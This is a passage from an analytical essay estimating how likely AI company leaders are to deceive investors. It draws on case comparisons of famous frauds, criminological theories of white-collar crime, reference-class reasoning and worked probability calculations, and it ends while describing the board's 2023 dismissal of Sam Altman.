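| Directors lack relevant expertise | Absent: several were experts in finance or accounting | Present: few knew blood testing | Present: many companies had no working board | Partly present: no audit committee until 2019 |
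| Dealings with related parties | Present: the finance chief's partnerships | Absent as a main method | Present: Alameda and loans to executives | Alleged, through partner companies |
| Weak auditing | Present, despite a leading firm | Present: investors saw no audited accounts | Present: no audited accounts found for Alameda | Present, despite a leading firm |
| Doubters punished or sidelined | Present: Andersen reassigned a partner at Enron's request | Present: lawyers pursued former employees | Present: FTX paid to settle with some people who raised concerns | Present: lawsuits, and a lawyer who lost his job |
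| Prestigious backers | Present: major banks | Present: famous investors and directors | Present: leading investment funds | Present: a €900 million deal arranged by SoftBank |
| Deferential regulators | Present: exemptions and little scrutiny | Mostly absent: laboratory inspectors acted | Mixed: light oversight abroad, stricter at LedgerX | Present: BaFin acted against critics |

Founder control, the condition most often discussed for AI companies, was absent at Enron and Wirecard. Enron's board could have dismissed Skilling or Fastow at any meeting, whereas Theranos's directors could not dismiss Holmes. Enron also shows that expert directors are not enough to prevent fraud if they depend on managers and auditors for nearly everything they know.

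All four companies had weak auditing, but this is less informative than it seems, because a fraud that lasts for years must have got past any auditor the company had. The same is partly true of regulators. A condition is useful as a warning only if it is visible before the fraud comes out. The large consulting fees Enron paid its auditors and the lack of audited accounts at Theranos were both visible beforehand.

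How the four companies treated doubters is the most interesting of their shared conditions, because silencing doubters can help keep a fraud hidden. But honest companies also sue critics they think are wrong and dismiss employees who complain. Since all four cases are frauds, they can't show how often honest companies do this.

### Why famous frauds mislead

People study these companies because they were frauds, so comparing them leaves out honest companies with the same features. Google and Facebook both had young founders with voting control, famous investors and employees who believed in a mission, and neither collapsed in an accounting fraud.

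A 1999 accounting study cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has the same problem. It examined 200 companies with fraudulent accounts and found that their boards seemed "dominated by insiders" and that their audit committees rarely met. Many small honest companies had boards like that too, which makes these traits less useful as a warning. When the COSO study of alleged frauds from 1998 to 2007 compared accused companies with similar ones that weren't accused, it found relatively few differences between their boards.

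Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of companies are committing fraud, and that 90% of those companies and 40% of honest ones have a certain feature, such as an admired founder whom nobody challenges. Of 1,000 companies, 45 of the 50 frauds and 380 of the 950 honest companies would have the feature.

| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies | 45 | 5 | 50 |
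| Honest companies | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 425 companies with the feature (10.6%) are frauds, even though 90% of frauds have it. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 40%, or 2.25, so the feature roughly doubles a low probability of fraud. Raising the probability from 5% to 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 19, which means that fewer than one in 20 honest companies could have the feature.

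The feature's absence is more informative in this example. Only 5 of the 575 companies without it, or 0.9%, are frauds. Open challenges from employees and directors would therefore reduce suspicion of an AI company leader more than a lack of challenges would increase it.

Features like those in the table tend to occur together, so finding several of them raises the probability less than it would if they were independent. A founder who controls the votes, for example, can choose friendly directors, who are then less likely to protect employees who complain. If three features were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, finding all three would raise the probability from 5% to 37%. In the extreme case where every company with one of the features also has the other two, finding all three would raise it only to 10.6%, the same as finding one.

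Four cases are also too few to establish that a feature is common even among frauds. If half of all frauds had a given feature, all four companies would share it by chance one time in 16. With seven such features, each independent of the others, the chance that all four companies would share at least one is about 36%.

Famous frauds are also not typical of fraud in general. Each of these four involved huge losses and ended in the company's collapse, which is partly why so much evidence about them is public. A fraud that a company quietly stopped, or that nobody discovered, would not be on the list. Journalists played a large part in exposing all four, but they exposed only a small share of the American frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied.

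## What theories of white-collar crime predict

A fraud rate from one group of companies applies to another only if fraud has similar causes in both. If startup founders lie mostly because they are about to run out of money, their fraud rate is a poor guide to the conduct of Alphabet's head. If they lie mostly because their boards can't stop them, the rate is a better guide to the conduct of the head of a founder-controlled company like Meta.

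Criminologists have proposed several causes of white-collar crime. Most of them studied embezzlers, middle managers or teenagers, so their theories may not hold for the heads of very large companies. But each theory leads to a testable prediction about AI company leaders.

### Learning from colleagues

Edwin Sutherland, an American sociologist, introduced the idea of white-collar crime in a 1939 lecture. Criminologists at the time blamed crime mainly on poverty, because most of the offenders they studied were poor. Sutherland (1940) replied in *White-Collar Criminality* that their samples left out businesspeople, whose offenses usually went to regulators or civil courts. His theory of differential association holds that people learn crime from others who already practice it, and that whether they offend depends largely on how often and how closely they deal with lawbreakers compared with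 law-abiding people. He argued that many white-collar criminals leave college "with some idealism" and then join a business where an illegal practice is customary, and that competition spreads the practice to companies that would rather obey the law.

If Edwin Sutherland was right that people learn white-collar crime from their associates, deceptive practices should spread between AI companies as staff move. Suppose one company routinely misreported safety tests to a regulator. The practice should then be more common at companies that had hired its senior staff than at other AI companies. If it were equally common at both, the prediction would be wrong.

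Stock option backdating provides a good test. Many technology companies secretly backdated options to a day when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby, 2009) found that companies were more likely to start backdating if they shared a director with a company that already did it. Harvard Magazine's *What leads executives to break the law?* describes how a software company founded by Ben Horowitz almost adopted the practice. His new finance chief suggested it because her previous employer's lawyer and auditors had approved it. A legal adviser from outside Silicon Valley told Horowitz it was unlawful. The finance chief later went to prison briefly over backdating at her previous company.

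Donald Cressey, a former student of Sutherland's, tested parts of the theory on about 125 prisoners who had abused positions of financial trust. In *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (1952), he concluded that they had used the ordinary skills of their jobs rather than methods learned from criminals. One accountant pointed out that courses on detecting embezzlement also show students how to embezzle. Cressey still believed the prisoners had picked up their excuses from other people, but in at least 80% of cases neither he nor the prisoner could identify the source. Without knowing the sources, nobody can calculate the balance of good and bad influences on which the full theory depends.

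### A problem that can't be shared

Cressey developed his own explanation in *Other People's Money* (1953). A trusted person has a financial problem that he feels he can't tell anyone about. He realizes he can solve it secretly by abusing his position, and he finds a way to do so while still thinking of himself as honest. Many of Cressey's prisoners had told themselves they were only "borrowing" the money. According to O'Reilly's *Share Trading, Fraud and the Crash of 1929*, keeping the problem secret also cut them off from dispassionate advice.

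Under this theory, an AI company leader's first false statement would follow a specific problem that he has hidden from the directors, such as a shortage of cash or a model that can't do what a customer was promised. The records of a proven case would contradict this if they showed that the directors knew about the problem, or that no such problem existed when the lying began.

Later writers turned Cressey's account into the fraud triangle of pressure, opportunity and rationalization, which auditors now use widely. The triangle is a useful checklist, but it is much harder to disprove than Cressey's account, because almost any offender had some pressure, some opportunity and some excuse.

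Cressey did not compare his subjects with honest employees who had similar problems, and honest chief executives also often keep bad news to themselves for a while. Other researchers repeated his interviews with a new group of 25 federal prisoners, and about half of the men described no problem of this kind. Cressey also left out people who had taken a job intending to steal.

### Goals out of reach

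Strain theory attributes the pressure to commit crime to society rather than to a personal secret. Robert Merton argued in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) that Americans learn to want wealth but don't all have lawful ways to get it. Some pursue it by unlawful means, which he called innovation. Steven Messner and Richard Rosenfeld added in *Crime and the American Dream* (1994) that economic goals have come to dominate American families, schools and politics, which weakens the restraints these institutions would otherwise provide.

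The theory predicts more fraud at a company when its lawful business can't deliver the results that investors or managers expect. An AI company leader should therefore be most likely to start misreporting soon after growth falls behind the company's targets. This prediction would be wrong if most frauds at such companies began while results were ahead of target.

Two studies support the idea that underperformance makes corporate misconduct more likely. *Incentives to Cheat* examined restatements that followed accounting irregularities and found that misreporting was more likely when a company performed poorly relative to its aspirations. *When Do Firms Crack Under Pressure?* examined major legal claims against S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2017 and found that underperformance raised the risk of misconduct, especially where legal professionals had influence over decisions. The risk fell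 when other companies in the industry had been caught. This qualifies Sutherland's theory, since seeing others break the law can discourage people from doing the same if they also see the punishment.

*Financial Prominence and Financial Conditions* compared more than 250 public companies involved in securities fraud cases between 2005 and 2013 with more than 500 chosen at random. Thin profits, strong pressure to grow and prominence were each associated with a higher risk of fraud, and the first two mattered more at Fortune 500 companies. Washington State University's *Big name corporations more likely to commit fraud* (2021) summarizes this as large companies with strong growth being at greater risk than smaller, struggling ones. The SEC may watch famous companies more closely, which could explain some of the association with prominence, although the researchers tried to account for undetected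 fraud. The study also can't give a base rate, because the researchers chose how many comparison companies to include.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Sutherland thought that crime in investment and corporate management had been at least as extensive in the boom of the 1920s as at any time in the previous fifty years. *Why "good" firms do bad things* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2010) found more illegal activity at large manufacturers whose performance exceeded their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations. The effect of exceeding outsiders' expectations was stronger at more prominent firms.

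Elfenbein (2009), in *The More Successful a Company Becomes*, quotes Yuri Mishina's explanation that high performers usually can't keep up their results, and that investors punish famous companies severely for missing expectations. Managers may therefore risk being caught in wrongdoing rather than accept certain punishment from investors. Here the strain starts before results fall short, much as in Jensen's account of overvalued shares. The explanation is reasonable, but if success and failure both count as strain, no result could disprove strain theory. Its prediction about AI companies is useful only if it is limited in advance to companies that have fallen behind.

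### Excuses and slipping standards

In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza tried to explain how teenagers who accepted ordinary moral rules could still break them. They argued that offenders excuse the act to themselves beforehand, and that the excuse makes the act possible. They described five such excuses, or "techniques of neutralization". Offenders deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, claim that the victim deserved it, attack their accusers' motives, or appeal to a higher loyalty such as friendship.

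Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, heard similar excuses from convicted executives, which he describes in *The Psychology of White-Collar Criminals* (2016, reprinted 2018). David Myers, WorldCom's former controller, believed during the fraud that he was "doing the right thing" because the fraud kept the company and its jobs going. Scott London, a KPMG executive convicted of insider trading, called it "a very small thing dealing with small dollars". Others complained that prosecutors had singled them out for something everyone in their industry did.

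AI company leaders can appeal to an unusually strong higher loyalty, since several say they are building a technology that could transform or endanger the world. The theory therefore predicts that they would deceive people more readily when doing so seems to serve that mission than when it only makes them richer. The theory would be wrong about them if their proven offenses were mostly ordinary theft. BYU reports that ordinary employees were more likely to act unethically on their company's behalf if they believed in it and expected a reward.

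Convicted people have good reasons to invent an excuse afterward, so interviews with them can't show that the excuse helped cause the crime. Robert Agnew's 1994 study is better evidence because it followed adolescents over time. Those who accepted excuses for violence were more likely to be violent later. No one has done a similar study of chief executives.

Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the booster rockets' seals after flights. Each time, they studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and continued. They accepted a growing range of damage, until insiders considered normal a decision that outsiders saw as reckless. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

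*Boiling the Frog Slowly* (2018) suggests that false accounts can develop in a similar way. It is based on interviews with 13 former senior executives, mostly in finance, who had helped issue false statements at companies whose annual revenue averaged over $8 billion. They became involved gradually, partly by following others' cues about what was appropriate and complying with their decisions or requests.

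If an AI company came to mislead a regulator this way, its records should show a series of small exceptions to its own standards, each slightly larger than the last. A single large lie with nothing leading up to it would count against the theory. But companies also relax standards for good reasons, such as evidence that a danger is smaller than they expected. Vaughan's engineers were not trying to deceive anyone either, so researchers would have to compare how standards loosened at dishonest companies and at honest ones.

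### Power without a check

Charles Tittle's control balance theory, published in 1995, compares how much control people have over others with how much others have over them. Tittle expected people to behave best when the two are about equal, as Hunt and Topalli (2019) explain in *To Control or Be Controlled*. In his theory, people with too little control turn to acts such as theft or vandalism, while those with a surplus tend to use their position to exploit others. His examples of such exploitation include price-fixing, influence peddling and profiting from work that endangers employees.

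Piquero and Piquero (2006), in *Control Balance and Exploitative Corporate Crime*, tested control balance theory on 87 graduate business students. The students read about a sales manager and said whether they would encourage a new employee to inflate sales figures. Those with a control surplus were more likely to say they would, but a control deficit did not have this effect. The study measured stated intentions in an imaginary case, and the students had never run a company.

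Hunt and Topalli instead studied 445 confirmed cases of misconduct among an American financial company's sales staff from 2004 to 2012. They treated staff who worked from home, with little supervision, as having a control surplus. Offenders in this group had about 1.6 times the odds of other offenders of having broken company policy, ethics rules or non-compete agreements rather than having committed theft, forgery or contract fraud. Each doubling of an offender's time at the company raised those odds by about 46%.

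Everyone in the data had offended, so the study can't show whether a control surplus makes misconduct more likely. Hunt and Topalli note that staff with a medium length of service had the fewest cases, as the theory predicts. Without knowing how many honest staff had served that long, we can't tell whether this group offended at a lower rate. Experienced staff also know more about the company's systems, so opportunity could explain the result as well as control.

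Musk and Zuckerberg have the largest control surpluses among leaders of the main American AI companies, at least inside those companies. Tittle's theory predicts more exploitation at companies with leaders like them than at companies where a board can dismiss the chief executive. It doesn't clearly predict more securities fraud, because Tittle originally listed fraud among the acts of people with too little control. The link between founder control and detected fraud at startups supports the general worry about unchecked power but doesn't fit his original categories well. In 2004 he accepted that people with a surplus may commit other kinds of offenses, which made the theory more realistic but harder to test.

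### Opportunity

In *White-Collar Crime: An Opportunity Perspective* (2009), Michael Benson and Sally Simpson focus more on what makes a crime possible than on why someone wants to commit it. They point out that white-collar offenders have lawful access to what they misuse, are usually far from their victims, and do things that look like normal business. *Applying the opportunity perspective to corporate offending and victimization* (Benson and Sun, 2026) extends the approach to crimes by companies.

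This theory is better at predicting what an AI company would lie about than which leader would lie. Auditors check revenue at a listed company, but outsiders can see much less of its internal safety tests or how it uses its newest models. The theory therefore predicts more false statements about the tests and the models than about revenue. Known cases are a poor test of this, because weak outside scrutiny makes lies both easier to tell and harder to discover. In a fair test, inspectors would examine both kinds of statement equally closely, and the prediction would fail if they found as many false statements about revenue.

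Motive and opportunity probably work together to produce white-collar crime. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* studied 80 American industrial companies and found more serious environmental violations in less profitable industries. Company size, decentralization and ethical climate mattered in combination with other factors. With only 80 companies and so many possible combinations of factors, some of these results could be due to chance.

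Opportunity alone also can't explain why so few people take it. All but one of Cressey's prisoners said anyone in their job could have done the same thing just as easily.

### Executives who didn't think about it

Few of the nearly 50 convicted executives Soltes got to know described weighing the gains from a crime against the chance and consequences of being caught. He had begun by assuming that executives make this calculation, which is how the economist Gary Becker modeled crime and how the chief executive in the software example reached her 25% threshold. But London told him, "I just never really thought about the consequences". Sam Waksal, the founder of the drug company ImClone, told his daughter to sell her shares even though he knew that the SEC monitored such trades.

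Soltes (2016) argues that people usually rely on a gut feeling to warn them that they are about to hurt someone, and that this feeling is weaker when the harm is distant or abstract. Ethics Unwrapped's *Why They Do It* quotes his book as saying that offending executives "never even stopped to consider" that they would harm real people. The theory could apply strongly to AI company leaders, who make quick decisions that affect millions of people they will never meet. If so, records of any proven misconduct should show hurried choices with little discussion. Leaders who regularly consult an independent adviser, as Horowitz did, should also offend less. Emails showing careful planning would be evidence against the theory. If those emails dated from the start of the misconduct, they would also be evidence against Vaughan's theory of gradual drift.

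Soltes's interviews are weak evidence about how most fraud happens. Claiming not to have thought about a crime sounds better than admitting to planning it, and one executive joked to Soltes about practicing false regret for a parole hearing. Some interviewees who had received lenient sentences for testifying against others told him stories that differed from their sworn testimony.

Careful offenders may also be missing from the data because nobody caught them. Suppose half of dishonest executives plan their frauds and are caught 10% of the time, while the other half act on impulse and are caught 50% of the time. The average chance of being caught would be 30%, close to the estimate for large public companies. Impulsive executives would make up 83% of those caught, but only half of all offenders.

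The same problem affects Cressey's work and every other theory built on prisoners. In *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?*, Sutherland (1945) counted 547 decisions by courts and regulators against 70 large American corporations. Criminal courts made only 9% of them.

### Where strain and control balance disagree

Strain theory and control balance theory predict a higher risk of misconduct at different AI companies and at different times. The ratings below are rough judgments about each leader's position, based on the company's finances and voting rights in late 2026. They are not evidence about anyone's conduct.

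| AI company leader | Pressure from missed goals | Power that the board can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Highest, with large losses and a delayed listing | Limited, though he survived one dismissal |
| Dario Amodei | Low until growth falls short | Limited |
| Sundar Pichai | Low | Limited |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Low | High |
| Elon Musk | Uncertain, because SpaceX has several businesses | Highest |

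If strain matters most, investors should watch OpenAI more closely now, and Anthropic once its growth falls short of their expectations. If control matters most, they should worry more about Meta and SpaceX, even in good years. Mishina and colleagues' results suggest instead watching a famous company that is beating expectations, as Anthropic was when it listed.

The famous frauds don't settle how much fraud depends on pressure to meet targets and how much on a leader's control of the company. Enron's leaders had no voting control and were trying to hide losses, while Holmes and Bankman-Fried had control and had also promised more than they could deliver. A better test would compare many companies with proven frauds to honest ones, checking whether each fraud began after a missed target and whether the board could have dismissed the leader at the time.

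For now, strain theory has better support, because researchers have tested it on hundreds of real companies, including honest ones. Of the two tests of control balance theory in business, one measured students' intentions and the other studied only offenders. Both theories could be partly right, and a founder-controlled company that begins to miss its targets would be a concern under either.

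## Choosing a comparison group and working out a number

Strain theory and control balance theory also support different comparison groups for an AI company. Fraud rates differ between such groups, so anyone estimating a rate has to choose one group or combine several.

### One person, many groups

In *The Logic of Chance* (first published in 1866), the English logician John Venn used invented figures to show why choosing a comparison group is difficult. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is English and has consumption. Based on the rate for English people, he should stay at home, but based on the rate for people with consumption, he should go. Both rates are correct. Everyone belongs to countless groups like these because everyone has countless attributes.

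The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he advised using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with consumption, if reliable figures for them existed. For an AI company leader, the narrowest group has eight members and no usable rate, so it has to be widened. It could be widened to include leaders of other large technology companies or leaders of AI startups, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which.

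Often the rates for two broad groups are known, but not the rate for companies that belong to both. Philosophers who follow Reichenbach usually hold that nothing can be inferred in this case. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues against this view. But any inference needs an assumption about how the groups are related. Suppose 3% of all companies commit fraud, compared with 5% of large ones and 9% of venture-backed ones. If size and venture backing are independent of each other, both among frauds and among honest companies, the odds for a large venture-backed company are

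(5/95) × (9/91) ÷ (3/97) ≈ 0.17

which is a probability of about 14%. If both features raise the risk for the same reason, such as pressure from investors, the true figure could be close to 9%.

Some philosophers hoped to avoid the problem by treating probability as something other than a frequency, such as a degree of belief. Alan Hájek replied in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem arises in any theory that tells people what their probabilities should be. He concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. If he is right, the probability that a given AI company leader will deceive investors depends on the group and evidence specified, and there is no single true figure.

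### The outside view

Psychologists have found that people make better predictions when they start from a comparison group, even an imperfect one. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for this in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which distinguished the inside view, a prediction based on the details of the case, from the outside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* defines the outside view as a prediction based on the outcomes of similar past situations.

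Kahneman's own experience was their main example. He belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum. Its members, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the work took eight years. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked the expert about comparable teams, and he recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years.

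Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar past projects, works out how far each one exceeded its budget, and adjusts the new budget accordingly. In 2004 guidance for the British government, he and his colleagues advised planners of rail projects to add 40% to a budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. The method works well for railways because their final costs eventually become known. Most frauds stay hidden, so a count of known frauds has to be corrected for the undetected ones.

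Philip Tetlock found in forecasting tournaments that the best forecasters tend to start with a base rate and adjust it for the details. About an hour of training, which included advice on comparison groups, improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The forecasters could learn from their mistakes because most questions had public answers within a year or so, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on estimates of hidden fraud.

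The phrase "outside view" can also make a weak argument sound scientific. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people used the phrase for many different methods and recommended giving it up. Comparing an AI company leader to Elizabeth Holmes, for example, is an analogy and doesn't give a base rate.

Kahneman advised using more than one comparison group, and thought Flyvbjerg would agree. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he said that if the groups give similar answers, those answers are probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking."

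### Six possible groups

The scores below are judgments. Similarity means similarity to the main American AI companies.

| Group | Rate | Similarity | Sample size | Quality of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public companies | 5.3% begin an alleged fraud each year, including hidden cases | Medium | High: 241 cases | High: researchers estimated the hidden share |
| Venture-backed startups that raised at least $10 million | About 0.2% begin a detected fraud each year | Medium | High: several hundred cases | Low |
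| Newly listed venture-backed companies | 8.6% face a class action over their first two years | High | Medium: about 140 cases | Medium |
| Chief executives of S&P 1500 companies | 0.5% lose their jobs for misconduct each year | Medium | Medium: 153 cases | Medium: boards often hide the reason |
| Founder-controlled technology companies | No direct count; perhaps 14% face a class action over their first two years | High for Meta and SpaceX | Low | Medium |
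| Leaders of earlier strategic industries | No reliable rate | High in political importance, low in finance | Low | Low |

The startup rate is the 0.48% prevalence divided by an average fraud duration of about 2.4 years (28 months in the SEC cases in *Venture Fraud* and 29 months in the Westlaw cases). Unlike the 5.3% figure, it leaves out hidden fraud.

Newly listed venture-backed companies are the closest group with a reasonable number of cases. Nearly half of the class actions against them covered periods that began in the year of listing, so it would be wrong to turn 8.6% over two years into 4.3% a year and assume that rate continues.

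Founder-controlled technology companies seem the most natural comparison for Meta and SpaceX. Nobody has published a fraud rate for this group, but *Venture Fraud* found that, among newly listed venture-backed companies, dual-class shares were associated with a higher risk of a class action, by 80% of the average risk. If a quarter of these companies had dual-class shares and the average was 8.6%, the rate would be about 14% for dual-class companies and 7% for the others. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it is more direct evidence on founder control than the studies of accounting quality.

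Leaders of railroads, oil companies and aircraft makers also worked in industries that governments considered vital, and some broke the law. Thomas Jones, the chief executive of the aircraft maker Northrop, pleaded guilty in 1974 to making illegal campaign contributions and kept his job. In 1976, the chairman and vice chairman of Lockheed resigned over payments to foreign officials. Deciding who else belongs in the comparison group is difficult because a list of known scandals leaves out the honest leaders.

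One count from that period avoids this problem. A US House committee reported in 1977 that more than 400 companies, including 117 (23%) of the Fortune 500, had admitted making questionable or illegal payments, many of them after the SEC encouraged companies to come forward. The count covers payments to officials, not lies to investors, and doesn't show which chief executives knew. But it shows how much misconduct can come to light when companies have a reason to confess.

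### Close groups and large groups

A comparison group that closely resembles AI company leaders is usually small, so its rate is uncertain. If 2 of 10 leaders in a very similar industry had committed fraud, the rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. With 200 of 1,000 leaders from a broader group, the interval would narrow to about 18% to 23%, but the rate might not apply as well to AI company leaders.

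Insurers face the same choice when they set a price for a new kind of customer. They often use a weighted average, in which the close group's weight is

n / (n + k)

where n is the number of cases in the close group and k reflects how similar the broad group is to it. The more similar the two groups are, the larger k should be. Suppose 4 of 40 close companies committed fraud (10%), compared with 5% of a broad group, and k is 100. The close group gets a weight of 40/140, or 29%, and the combined rate is 6.4%. With 400 close companies, the weight would be 80% and the combined rate 9%.

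The formula can't be used to choose a group, because the groups differ in what researchers counted as well as in size. Averaging 5.3% with 0.2% would mix a rate that includes hidden fraud with one that doesn't. It is better to start with large public companies, the only group with a measured correction for hidden cases, and use the startup data to adjust for control and valuation. Newly listed companies can then serve as a check.

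### Material deception of investors

Consider an unnamed leader who controls the votes at a large listed AI company with a very high valuation. The aim is to estimate the probability that this person will begin a material deception of investors within five years, whether or not anyone finds out.

For frauds that later come to light, dividing prevalence by duration gives the rate at which they start, about 1.8% a year for class actions and 0.9% for SEC cases. Neither measure is clearly better, so 1.3% is a reasonable middle value. Dividing 1.3% by the detection likelihood of 0.33 gives 3.9% a year for all such frauds, detected or not. The detection likelihood is uncertain. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected, and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

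The next step is to convert the rate for companies into a rate for chief executives. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of alleged accounting frauds, but that share is probably too high for a huge company, and some settled cases involve honest mistakes. But the University of St. Gallen warns that a startup with few layers of management may still concentrate information and decisions in its founder. To allow for all this, the calculation uses a middle value of 0.5, with a range from 0.3 to 0.7, though this is its least well-supported number.

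The adjustment for valuation and founder control carries the greatest risk of double counting. Among large public companies, the prevalence of detected fraud, measured by class actions, was 4.8% in 2000–2001, compared with 3.4% for the whole period and 2.3% at its end. The ratio of 4.8 to 3.4 is about 1.4, which is within the earlier range of 1 to 1.5 for the effect of high valuations. But multiplying 4.8% by 1.4 would count that effect twice, because the 4.8% comes from boom years and already includes it.

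Valuation and founder control also overlap. *Venture Fraud* found that startups first funded in hot markets later had more founder-friendly contracts and more investors, so the extra fraud associated with hot markets already includes some of the effect of founder control. In the startup data, a 10% higher valuation was associated with a 28% higher risk of fraud, after adjusting for board control. The researchers attribute most of this to investors' high expectations, though a valuable company is also more attractive to sue. The average valuation in the data was $23 million, so this relationship is not a reliable guide to the risk at a company worth $1 trillion.

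The earlier range for founder control was 1 to 1.4, but the dual-class result justifies an upper value of about 1.8. Multiplying the middle values for the two adjustments (1.25 and 1.2) gives 1.5, and multiplying the upper values gives 2.7. Because the two adjustments overlap, 1.4 and 2 seem more reasonable.

With the middle values, the yearly risk is

0.013 ÷ 0.33 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.028

and the five-year risk is

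1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. The last column below shows how far that figure moves if one input changes and the others keep their middle values.

| Input | Value for a low estimate | Middle value | Value for a high estimate | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly start rate of frauds that come to light | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 9% to 17% |
| Detection likelihood | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10% to 18% |
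| Share in which the chief executive knowingly deceives investors | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8% to 18% |
| Multiplier for valuation and founder control | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 9% to 18% |

Using all the low values gives 3%, and using all the high values gives 42%. Both results are unlikely because they require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a fairer range is about 6% to 24%. For a leader without voting control, a multiplier of 1.25 gives about 12%, and no adjustment gives 9%.

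These figures would be somewhat lower if they allowed for repeat offenders, and they leave out any deception that began before the five years. If only a third of deceptions surface, this leader has about a 4% chance, not 13%, of beginning one that eventually becomes public.

### Checking the result against other groups

The data on newly listed companies lead to a similar estimate. Among all newly listed companies, venture-backed or not, 5.4% faced a class action in their first two years and 8.4% faced one at any time. If venture-backed companies follow the same pattern, their rate would rise from 8.6% to about 13% over a longer period. Halving that to allow for the chief executive's role gives between 6% and 7%. Dividing by the class-action detection likelihood of 0.47, to account for hidden fraud, raises the estimate to about 14%. This needs no adjustment for growth, because these companies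 were already young, venture-backed and mostly growing fast.

The risk estimated from the startup data depends heavily on the share of frauds assumed to come to light. Dividing the startups' 0.2% start rate by the large-company detection likelihood of 0.33, and keeping the other middle values, gives a five-year risk of 2%. If only one in 20 startup frauds comes to light, the risk is 13%. This matches the large-company estimate, but the match isn't independent evidence, because the one-in-20 figure was derived by assuming that startups commit as much fraud as large companies.

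In the large-company estimate, the chief executive's share of the blame affects the result slightly more than any other input. But the choice of comparison group can matter far more, mainly because nobody knows how much fraud at private companies goes undetected. A study that measured this would improve the estimate more than counting class actions for another decade.

### Removal for misconduct

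The rate at which boards remove chief executives for misconduct requires a different calculation. It already refers to individuals, so it doesn't need converting from companies. It needs a correction for dismissals that boards disguise as retirements, but not the correction for hidden fraud, since a board can't remove someone for misconduct it never discovers.

Take a leader whose board is free to act. The yearly rate for American chief executives is about 0.5%, and raising it to 0.7% allows for some disguised dismissals. Over five years, this gives

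1 − (1 − 0.007)⁵ ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4%. Some of this overlaps with the 13% for deceiving investors, so the two should not be added. The lowest count, 0.2% a year, gives 1%. The highest, 1.4%, gives 7%, but it covers more than chief executives' own conduct. Dismissals for ethical lapses are more common at the largest companies, so the true figure for a big AI company may lie in the upper half of this range.

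High valuations may tempt a chief executive to lie, but they also make directors more reluctant to lose someone investors admire, so they are not a good reason to raise the estimate for removal. Founder control much more clearly lowers that estimate, even though it raises the estimate for deception. If a founder's voting power prevented four out of five removals, the five-year risk of removal would fall from 3.4% to 0.7%. A long career without a dismissal is therefore poor evidence that a controlling founder is honest.

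### The chance that at least one leader does it

People who worry about the AI industry as a whole may care less about any one leader than about whether any of them will deceive investors. Suppose six leaders each have a 10% chance of doing so within five years. If the six cases are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

or 47%. If they are fully correlated, so that either all six do it or none does, the chance is only 10%. The expected number of leaders who deceive investors is 0.6 in both cases.

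The truth is probably in between. AI companies depend on the same investment boom, hire one another's staff and face the same regulators. If investors lose interest in AI, several leaders could come under pressure to mislead them at once. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a bad period, in which each leader has a 34% risk, and that each has a 2% risk otherwise. Each leader's average risk is still 10%, but the chance of at least one deception is 92% in the bad period and 11% otherwise, or about 31% overall.

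Uncertainty about the base rate has a similar effect. If all the leaders share the same true risk, and it is equally likely to be 4% or 16%, the chance of at least one deception is about 43%, even if they make their decisions independently. Using the average of 10% and assuming independence gives 47%, which is slightly too high.

Even a figure as high as 47% is no reason to suspect any particular leader, whose own risk is still 10%. If a third of deceptions come to light, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one leader begins a deception that eventually becomes public is only about 18%.

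## Updating on what is known of AI company leaders

The estimate of roughly 10% over five years is for a leader about whom nothing is known except the kind of company they run. But several AI company leaders have testified in court, settled with regulators or fought with a board, which is a reason to raise or lower the estimate for them.

Every leader should be judged by the same checklist of court findings, regulatory settlements, sworn testimony, board actions, broken public commitments and late disclosures. The weight of each item depends on whether it is proven, how the leader replied, and whether it concerns the leader's own conduct or only the company's.

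### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Four of the six directors acted without Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company the same day. The directors did not say publicly what Altman had concealed.

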